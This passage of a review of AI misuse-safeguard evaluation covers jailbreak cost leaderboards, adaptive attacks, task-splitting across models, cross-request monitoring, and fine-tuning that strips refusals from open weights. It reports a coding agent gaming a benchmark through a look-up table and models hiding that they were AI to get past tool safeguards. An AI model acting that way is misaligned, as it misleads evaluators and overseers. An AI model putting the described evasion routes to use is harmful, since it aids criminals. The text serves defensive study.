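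The exact prices depend on how the attacker works. Someone who skipped the quick check would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried. An attacker without their software might pay much more, or nothing if he copied someone else's jailbreak.

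The $14,200 figure appears wherever random search found nothing. It is a statistical lower limit, based on the rule of three, not a price at which anyone broke the system. Because it is the same in every such cell, it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to attackers who use random search. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods, which they left out, can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The leaderboard is therefore good at exposing weak safeguards but much less informative about strong ones.

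Biology stands out because random search found no universal jailbreak there, even for the two weaker systems. This fits AISI's finding that companies defend biology best, but some of the effect may come from the automated graders, which missed a third of the successful biology attempts that people checked. If they missed the same share at random in the full test, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The graders can't explain the whole effect, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its defences only in biology.

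Timm and colleagues use these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably yields practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber-attacks. They recommend several layers of defence, including filters on requests and replies, monitoring of the model's reasoning and probes on its internal activations. They call the standard a minimum because more than one company already uses such defences and has described them publicly, so a company that fails could have done better by copying its competitors.

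Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short of this standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail it in these tests, but Timm and colleagues caution that meeting the standard doesn't make a system secure. That seems right, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and most kinds of harm. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests also would not count as universal, although it could be very useful to a criminal.

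### A newer model that was easier to break

Fable 5 has since faced attacks that do adapt. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested it alongside Opus 4.8 and a later release, Fable 5.1, for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). An uncensored open-weight model ran the attacks without a human expert, using 7,826 harmful requests that ranged from malware and child exploitation to copyright infringement and bad financial advice. Five AI models from different companies judged each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

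All three models faced two kinds of attack. In adaptive search, the attacker model revised its prompts based on the replies. In one-shot persuasion, it reworded the request only once.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success rate, one-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success rate, both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
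| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell with Fable 5.1, a smaller update within the same generation, mainly because persuasion worked more often. For requests about crime and economic harm, the category that includes fraud, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

Other weaknesses shrank. On child-safety requests, adaptive search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. A single overall score would hide these differences, and a company that updates its assistant can't assume that the previous version's test results still hold for the uses it cares about.

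It is harder to say how much of the decline is real. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and used a newer attacker model from the same Qwen family, so a better attacker could account for part of the gap. Franco responds that a stronger attacker should have improved both kinds of attack about equally. This is less convincing, because a newer model might have improved more at persuasive writing than at searching. Franco also argues that a stronger attacker shouldn't have made child-safety attacks less successful, and their lower success is good evidence that the target itself had changed. Franco claims that the gap under adaptive search disappears when unanswered attempts are excluded, but the study's figures still show 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco acknowledges that nobody has run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

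Fable 5 does best no matter how many of the five judges have to agree, but the ranking of the other two models depends on that number. If only one or two have to agree, Opus 4.8 does worst instead of Fable 5.1. The judges also differed in strictness, with one confirming 20% of the answers it saw and another confirming 66.5%. No one has checked their verdicts by hand on a large scale.

Franco attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search to how often it replied rather than how well it resisted when it did. That distinction helps explain the model's behaviour, but it matters less in a test of safeguards, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed whatever the cause. It matters more whether Fable 5 also refuses many honest users, which is unknown because the study included no innocent requests.

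Franco did not reproduce the filters, monitoring and other controls that a company may add to a consumer product, and expects them to lower the success rates. The study's list of harms also has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, where Anthropic has concentrated its classifiers. The study is therefore better evidence about everyday misuse than about catastrophic misuse.

### Do the tests agree?

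Two of these studies tested Fable 5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts to build one, while Franco collected 620 harmful answers. These results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Timm and colleagues looked for a single method that works on most requests about weapons or cyber-attacks. Franco counted every harmful answer on a much longer list of subjects and let the attacker tailor its prompt to each request. When Franco used fixed disguises instead, only 17 of about 47,000 attempts on Fable 5 succeeded, which is much closer to what Timm and colleagues found.

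Measures of effort are also hard to compare. AISI's experts needed just over seven hours for one system, while a participant in Anthropic's programme reported 100 hours for another. The experts, their access and the target questions were all different, and the 100 hours are one person's own estimate, so the ratio between the two times doesn't measure the systems' relative strength. Dollars per jailbreak can't be converted into hours. Attack success rates are hard to compare for the same reasons, so systems can't be ranked by combining results from several studies.

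AISI and FAR.AI separately found a very large gap between the best and worst defended systems, and both found that a system can be strong in one domain and weak in another. AISI used experts and FAR.AI mostly used software, so their methods are unlikely to explain either finding.

The evidence that attacks on the best-defended systems now take more effort is good but less firm. AISI's two timings, its reported view of OpenAI's safeguards and Anthropic's series of classifier tests all support this conclusion, but the timings cover only two systems, the view comes from OpenAI's own post, and Anthropic's counts are small. The automated attack from February 2026 could also reduce the effort again for anyone able to reproduce it. Franco's results are a further warning that a safeguard can unintentionally get weaker from one release to the next.

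No one has shown any of these systems to be unbreakable. AISI broke every system it tested, and outside experts broke one of Anthropic's designs after bounty participants had failed. The best results on the leaderboard, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, come only from static attacks and predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither FAR.AI nor Franco tested Astra, although Franco used a version of it as a judge.

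## What does a test of one model behind one interface leave out?

FAR.AI and Franco attacked one model at a time, with requests that were plainly harmful beneath any disguise. A criminal can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and take them to separate conversations, accounts or companies. A system that resists every jailbreak on the leaderboard could still help him with those parts. He can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it on his own computer without most of the safeguards that the leaderboard measures.

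### Innocent parts of a harmful task

Fraudsters already misuse language models through requests that look harmless individually. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, and no single request revealed the false identity that made the applications fraudulent.

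A per-request test misses this because its designers choose requests that are harmful in themselves, which leaves out the innocent-looking parts. Even if those parts were included, the grader would score each reply separately, and none would count as a success for the attacker.

Filters have the same difficulty. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divided 253 harmful tasks into 1,522 parts, about six per task, and had three guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) judge every part. The guards labelled about 97% of the parts benign, and a human annotator agreed with each guard on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150. This suggests the guards were mostly right about the parts, so making them stricter would mainly block honest users. If the labels were independent, all six parts of a task would pass unflagged about 83% of the time (0.97⁶).

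*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) made an early case that testing models one by one is inadequate. It pointed out that many malicious tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but malicious work. An attacker can give the difficult part to a leading model, which would refuse the malicious part, and the malicious part to a weaker open model, which probably won't. In one experiment, the researchers tried to produce programs with deliberate security flaws on 300 tasks, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's leading model, never succeeded alone.

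| Weak model | Success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |

Nobody jailbroke Opus to get these results. It did only harmless work, so the results would have been the same even if it refused every malicious request. The last column gives a rough measure of uplift, because it shows what the stronger model added for someone who already had the weaker one. The gain varies a lot. Jones and colleagues emphasise the largest, for Llama 2 70B, but Mixtral gained only six points. They used GPT-4 to grade the programs and argue that gains this large would still appear with a better grader. That seems fair for Llama 2 70B but less so for Mixtral.

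Brown and colleagues wanted harder questions that a weak model couldn't answer and a well-guarded one would refuse, since a test needs both properties to measure uplift and defence together. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50, all multiple-choice questions in biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and 18.7% under the most successful jailbreak they tried. When a weak model divided the questions into parts for GPT-5 and assembled its replies, the rate rose to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, answered 64.7% correctly without any attack, and jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than division did (88.7% against 82.0%). Division therefore seems to add most where refusals are strongest, so a developer that improves only its refusals may push attackers towards division.

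The 50.6% needs careful interpretation because a guesser gets some multiple-choice questions right, and the "correct" answers are those on which three AI models agreed. The researchers also kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, so the result shows that uplift is possible but is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would get it. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, which is more encouraging for defenders. Many of the parts evidently did not look innocent enough, and a company that kept logs would have had a record of refusals to examine.

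### Monitoring across requests

To use that trail, the company has to judge requests together. Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps. They scored detectors by the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector trained on examples of the attacks scored 0.89 on single jailbreak prompts but only 0.76 on the parts of divided tasks. They then had a larger model read each user's most suspicious requests side by side, which raised its score from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of what a user sent.

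Newer monitors may do better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares fourteen ways of using one model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4, to spot divided tasks. Ten could stay within a fixed limit on false alarms, and those ten caught 78% to 96% of the harmful records. Mixing harmless requests into the records lowered that share by at most five percentage points.

All this assumes that the company can link a person's requests to each other, which it can't if he opens several accounts. A follow-up paper, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), describes a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's programming agent against about thirty victims, and a separate program split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign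 afterwards by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

The follow-up team built a monitor that tries to do this during the attack. An ordinary classifier first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups the request with earlier ones on similar subjects, whichever accounts they came from. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the latest request. This last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

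The team tested the monitor on simulated traffic, with cyber-attack exercises hidden among ordinary programming and web tasks. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of false refusals caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught over 80%. Its performance therefore depends on how rare attacks are, and they are presumably much rarer in a real service.

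The false alarms are the bigger problem. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An exchange is a smaller unit than a conversation, but a commercial service would probably still find the monitor's rate hard to accept. A campaign also counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, by which time the attacker might already have had most of what he wanted.

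Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts. But Brown and colleagues say this kind of monitoring helps with divided misuse and does not solve it. An attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts can still finish some of the task.

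One company's monitor also can't detect what happens at another company. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic would have seen a customer asking for ordinary programs, and no company would have seen the rest if the attacker ran the weak model on their own computer. Companies could compare suspicious accounts, with some loss of customer privacy, but they would have no logs from a model run locally.

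Clymer and colleagues' design lets a tester assemble an answer from several conversations, so it would cover a task that an attacker split up within one company's system. To cover tasks split across different systems, testers need several accounts and a weak model of their own, and the grader has to score the finished product. Testers should also record how well the weak model does without help. Jones and colleagues add that such testing should continue for as long as the model is available, because someone else could later release a model that can be combined with it to cause harm.

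### When the attacker has the weights

Once people can download a model, monitoring no longer works because the developer has no logs to read. An attacker can also run the model without the classifiers and remove its refusals by fine-tuning (training it further).

An evaluator therefore learns very little from jailbreaking the model as released. She has to alter it as an attacker could and measure how much capability comes back. She takes her budget from the threat model, which sets out how much computing power the attacker can buy, what data he can find, and whether he knows how to train a model. She fine-tunes the model within that budget, stopping at intervals to test for dangerous capabilities. She then compares the scores with those of a version that never had the safeguard, if one exists, and of models that anyone can already download. The result is a curve of recovered capability against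 spending, much like the evasion cost curve for a guarded system.

A cautious budget is harder to choose for a model with public weights than for a hosted one, because the developer can patch a hosted model but can't recall weights that people have copied. The budget should therefore allow for cheaper computing and better methods for as long as someone might use the model.

OpenAI ran a worst-case test of this kind in 2025, fine-tuning its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before release to see how dangerous it could become. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models on this test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded, according to Zhang, that the release could add new biological risk. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's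 Kimi K2, which people could already download, performed comparably, so on this measure the added risk can't have been large. OpenAI released the model that August.

Having the developer do the fine-tuning makes this a demanding test, because few attackers know as much about training a model as the company that built it. But the test covers only the methods OpenAI thought of in 2025. The same scores also give reason to worry if you compare gpt-oss with the closed model or with human experts, but may show little change if you compare it with the other open models.

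### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data might hold up better than refusals, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text with dual-use biology removed. Undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, each one an adjustment of the weights. Safeguards added after the main training have rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

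The same result looks much weaker when expressed in dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that those 10,000 steps would cost less than $100 at current prices for someone who had suitable text and knew how to use it. A developer that reports only the number of steps could leave readers far too confident in the filter.

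Maiwald's team, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran their own test on biological models. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden pieces of protein sequences, roughly as a chatbot's model learns from text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, an earlier study, had found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. But someone who tests a finished model usually can't tell how good it would have been if the viral data had been included.

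Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training the models themselves, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins mainly limited improvement on those proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter also made more difference in larger models, which is useful because developers worry most about those.

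The loss varied considerably between viral families, which the average does not show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for roughly three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. They were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations got worse, and some other families showed almost no loss. A developer could therefore report a filter as effective on average when it does very little against the viruses in its threat model.

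The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, which restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, cost $47 to $79, and used less than half a per cent as much data as the original training. Recovery cost more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle in much larger ones, though they tested nothing above 3 billion parameters. In its summary, published on 26 October 2026, AISI fairly describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

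The scores measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how such scores relate to the danger of an attack. The team trained each model only once, and for less time than the original versions, which may have understated the filter's effect. The result may also overstate that effect, because the team tried only one general kind of attack and a cheaper one may exist. They also left out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

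Maiwald and colleagues see some hope in that last point, because their models became good at a particular family of viruses only with data from that family. Restricting the data might therefore work where filtering alone fails. However, restrictions can't withdraw sequences that are already public, and further training on permitted data alone restored part of the lost ability to predict mutations. Restrictions would be more effective for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

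### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Developers of biological tools can also keep the weights private and decide who may use the tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with checks on whether users are legitimate. This protects against misuse only if the people the developer turns away can't get an equivalent tool elsewhere. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, could help people modify or build harmful tools themselves.

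AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether this is feasible in a companion study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They asked four coding agents to rebuild selected functions of three published tools. Each agent got either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, along with training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one measure.

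| Tool | Original code public? | Best result with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool (unnamed) | No | 101.4% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

A score above 100% shows only that the agent concentrated on the measure it knew the researchers would use, not that it built a better tool. On RFdiffusion3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well as the original by returning known structures from a look-up table. The researchers found this by comparing its output with a public database, and did not count the score. The failure on this tool is hard to interpret, because the original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware. Someone with a larger budget might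 do better.

Only one of the three tools was restricted, and the evidence on it is thin. All four agents came close to or beat the original tool's score, but that score measured only the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may not be useful. With ProteinMPNN, the agents may have remembered the original, since an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with only 3 of 24 for the restricted tool.

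Even so, the study weakens the case for two common precautions. Withholding the code did not protect the function the researchers tested. Publishing less about the method might not help much either, because agents given only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper averaged 84.5%, compared with 92.2% for those given the full paper. The agents could have partly relied on memory of the paper, which wouldn't help with a new tool. The study can't show how the agents would have done without the training data, which the researchers supplied. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend looking further at controls on data, as Maiwald's team does.

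The choice of agents also shows why testing one model is not enough. The researchers also tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refused. That refusal might count as a success in a test of Fable 5 alone, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did the work, and so did Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose best version of ProteinMPNN reached 97.7%. Building barriers into the tools may not help either. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found such safeguards ineffective, largely because several leading models misrepresented or concealed that they were AI systems.

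### Does a weaker model elsewhere make a safeguard pointless?

If Kimi K3 will do what Fable 5 refuses to do, Anthropic might ask what Fable 5's refusal achieves. This question is about what is usually called marginal risk, which Zhang defines as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. The case for judging models by marginal risk is strong. Safeguards block some legitimate questions, such as those of a vaccine researcher. If an attacker can get identical help from a free download, the researcher is still blocked and nobody is safer. Uplift is also measured against what a person could do without the system, so anyone who measures it has already accepted part of the argument.

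Judging safeguards by marginal risk becomes a problem when every developer does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have equally capable models, and that society can expect 100 units of harm a year if either model lacks safeguards but only 20 if both have them. If neither has safeguards, each company can correctly say that adding them would change nothing while the other's model is unprotected. Each then has a marginal risk of zero, yet together they account for 80 units of avoidable harm a year.

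How much a safeguard would prevent depends partly on who is asking. A company that can't influence its rival may be right that its own safeguard would prevent nothing this year, but a government that can set rules for both companies has no reason to treat either model as fixed.

Comparing each new model with the most dangerous one already available also lets danger accumulate. If each release may be 5% more dangerous than that baseline, ten releases in a row can raise the danger by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no developer added more than 5%. Open weights make this worse because nobody can withdraw a release that has raised the baseline. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its current rivals, would at least show the increase.

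The argument also assumes that the model elsewhere is a real substitute, and a weaker one often isn't. Jones and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B could do almost nothing alone, but became useful to an attacker once the attacker could also use Claude 3 Opus. This suggests that weak, unguarded models make access to a strong one more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues suggest that the marginal risk of even a well-behaved model could be large. This is a good reason not to dismiss safeguards on the strong model, although refusals alone wouldn't have stopped their attack.

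A test of one model also leaves out how soon attackers could get similar help from an open-weight model. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a safeguard on the newest closed model delays attackers by around half a year, until they can download a similarly capable model. That delay could help a lot, but only if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses that the new model can find.

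Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A developer that relies on a marginal risk argument should therefore have to test the supposed substitute as thoroughly as its own model, on the same tasks and assuming the same attacker. Eighty dollars' worth of fine-tuning is cheap for someone who knows how to train a model, but an amateur who has only used a chatbot may not be able to do it, so a safeguard on the chatbot could still make a difference.

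## How are likelihood and consequence turned into an estimate of risk?

How much difference a safeguard makes depends on how many people would try to misuse the system, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

In the invented CEO fraud from earlier, 1.35% of amateurs succeeded. If they make 2,000 attempts a year and each success costs £10,000, the expected harm is £270,000 a year. An AI system that doubled their chance of persuading an employee would raise the expected harm to £540,000. If the system also saved them enough work that they made twice as many attempts, it would reach £1.08 million.

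Each defence acts on at least one of these terms:

| Term | What the developer can do | What the rest of society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Check identities, ban accounts, report users to the police | Catch and prosecute offenders, which deters others |
| Chance of success | Train refusals, run classifiers, patch jailbreaks, remove knowledge from the model | Confirm payments by phone, fix software flaws |
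| Damage per success | Very little once someone has used the answer | Recall payments, keep backups, stockpile vaccines |

Some measures affect more than one term. A ban lowers the number of attempts if the fraudster gives up, and lowers his chance of success if it only delays him. The defences in the right-hand column also work against criminals who use a rival company's model or no AI at all.

### Converting evasion cost into risk

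Some red-team results need no further calculation. If getting round the safeguards clearly takes longer than the answers would save, experts can judge that a novice gains nothing from the assistant. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues use their uplift model, which compares the risk with the safeguarded assistant, R(post), to the risk if nobody had released it, R(none):

U = R(post) − R(none)

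R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals average the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt, from those who soon give up to those who persist for a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| U | Uplift: the expected damage per year that the assistant adds | Calculated |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
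| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| t | Time a person invests in an attempt | – |
| f(t) | How common each length of attempt is (a probability density) | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using dangerous capability evaluations |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated |
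| r | Number of harmful requests answered so far | – |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using dangerous capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |

The last equation moves the success curve to later dates. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so 90 requests take him 30 days with the unprotected assistant. If he needs another 30 days to get those requests past the safeguards, on day 60 he has the chance of success he would have had on day 30 without them.

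The paper, dated May 2025, prints p_pre instead of p_none in the formula for R(none). This must be a mistake, because R(none) is the risk with no assistant, and the paper defines p_none for that case. Anyone who used the printed formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one rather than with no assistant, and would conclude that releasing the safeguarded assistant reduces risk.

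Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, some of them familiar from their threat model:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, and just spend longer on them.
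6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing much from more.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year (a = 10) and each success does 1,000 units of damage (D = 1,000). The safeguards double the time needed, so someone who spends three months gets only as far as they would have in six weeks with the unprotected assistant.

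| Time invested | Share of people | Success without the assistant | Success with the unprotected assistant | Success with the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected damage per year** | | **13** | **86** | **34** |

The risk without the assistant is 10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 13, and the other two totals are calculated the same way. The assistant would add 73 units of damage a year without safeguards (86 − 13) and 21 with them (34 − 13). If the developer's limit on added damage is 30 units a year, the assistant passes with safeguards.

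But the developer is unlikely to know the number of attempts very well. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 30, the uplift could be anywhere from 6.3 to 63. It is more informative to work backwards from the limit. Each attempt adds 2.1 units, so the assistant stays within the limit if there are no more than about 14 attempts a year. An expert who couldn't defend an estimate of 10 might still have a view on whether 14 is too low. Some results don't depend on the number of attempts. For example, the safeguards remove 71% of the uplift whatever the values of a and D, because both multiply every risk in the table.

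The 10% of people who persist for a year account for 15 of the 21 units of uplift. If they made up 20% instead, and the one-month group shrank to 50%, the uplift would be 36 and the assistant would fail. A red team measures how long the safeguards delay people, so it can't find out how long criminals are willing to keep trying.

An average evasion time can also hide the novices who matter most, those who get past the safeguards quickly. Suppose half the novices find a jailbreak online and lose no time, while the other half need three times as long, so the average time still doubles. If the unprotected assistant gives a 1.5% chance of success after four months, the expected damage rises from 34 to 52 and the uplift from 21 to 39. The uplift model can represent this variation because E(r) is a random variable, but a developer who entered only the average would wrongly conclude that the assistant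 passes.

Treating the number of attempts as fixed is probably the assumption most likely to understate the risk. If the assistant made the project look feasible to more people and attempts rose from 10 to 15, R(post) would be 51 and the uplift 38. To keep the estimate cautious, the developer would have to choose a value of *a* that is high enough to include the newcomers.

If each attempt's chance of success is estimated correctly, the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. But the actual number can vary more around that average when attempts tend to succeed together. If several novices rely on the same jailbreak, for example, they may all succeed in the same year, and hospitals or banks could find that much harder to cope with than the same number of attacks spread over a decade.

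The damage figure is also an average, so expected harm doesn't show how likely very large losses are. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which combines written scenarios with loss distributions, takes the exponential distribution as its simplest case. If losses followed this distribution with an average of 1,000 units, fewer than one success in 20,000 would do more than 10,000 units of damage. If instead 99 successes in 100 did 100 units of damage and the other did 90,000, the average would be almost the same, but a loss above 10,000 units would be about 220 times as likely. A government planning for emergencies would want to know which of these cases it faced.

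The same example can include defences outside the company. If better hospital care halved the damage per success, R(post) would fall to 17 and the uplift to 10.5. Clymer and colleagues mention a more ambitious argument, that a model could strengthen society's defences so much that releasing it is safe on balance even if some people misuse it. In this example, the assistant would have to cut the damage per success by 62% just to return the total risk to 13. If the hospitals would have improved anyway, R(none) also falls, and the developer can't credit the assistant with the whole improvement.

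### Measuring uplift in people

Researchers can measure the difference between p_none and p_pre by giving people a task with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to run such trials and recommends testing the AI alone, people with the AI, and people with ordinary tools such as web search. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work.

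Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. This ratio makes different tasks comparable, but it can rank groups differently from expected harm. In the worked example, the unprotected assistant raises the one-month group's chance of success from zero to 0.1%, so the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. Yet this group accounts for only 6 of the 73 units of uplift, while the twelve-month group, whose ratio is only 5, accounts for 40.

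Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm in an uplift trial, whereas most behavioural research puts avoiding false alarms first. They say a trial should therefore have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. Because a small trial can easily miss a large effect, they also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

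The best evidence of this kind comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

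Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample, and a higher share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

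The headline result could easily mislead because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but they chose that analysis after seeing the results. The trial provides reasonable evidence against very large uplift for novices using those models, but only weak evidence about whether there was modest uplift or none.

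For the uplift model, the trial helps estimate p_pre but not p_post, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. If a ratio of 1.4 held for everyone in the worked example, the risk with the unprotected assistant would be about 18 instead of 86. At the top of the interval, the risk would be 34. That is an uplift of 21, which is within the limit of 30 even without safeguards. A developer couldn't rely on that for a system released today. The models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours' training in using them, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did at the bench.

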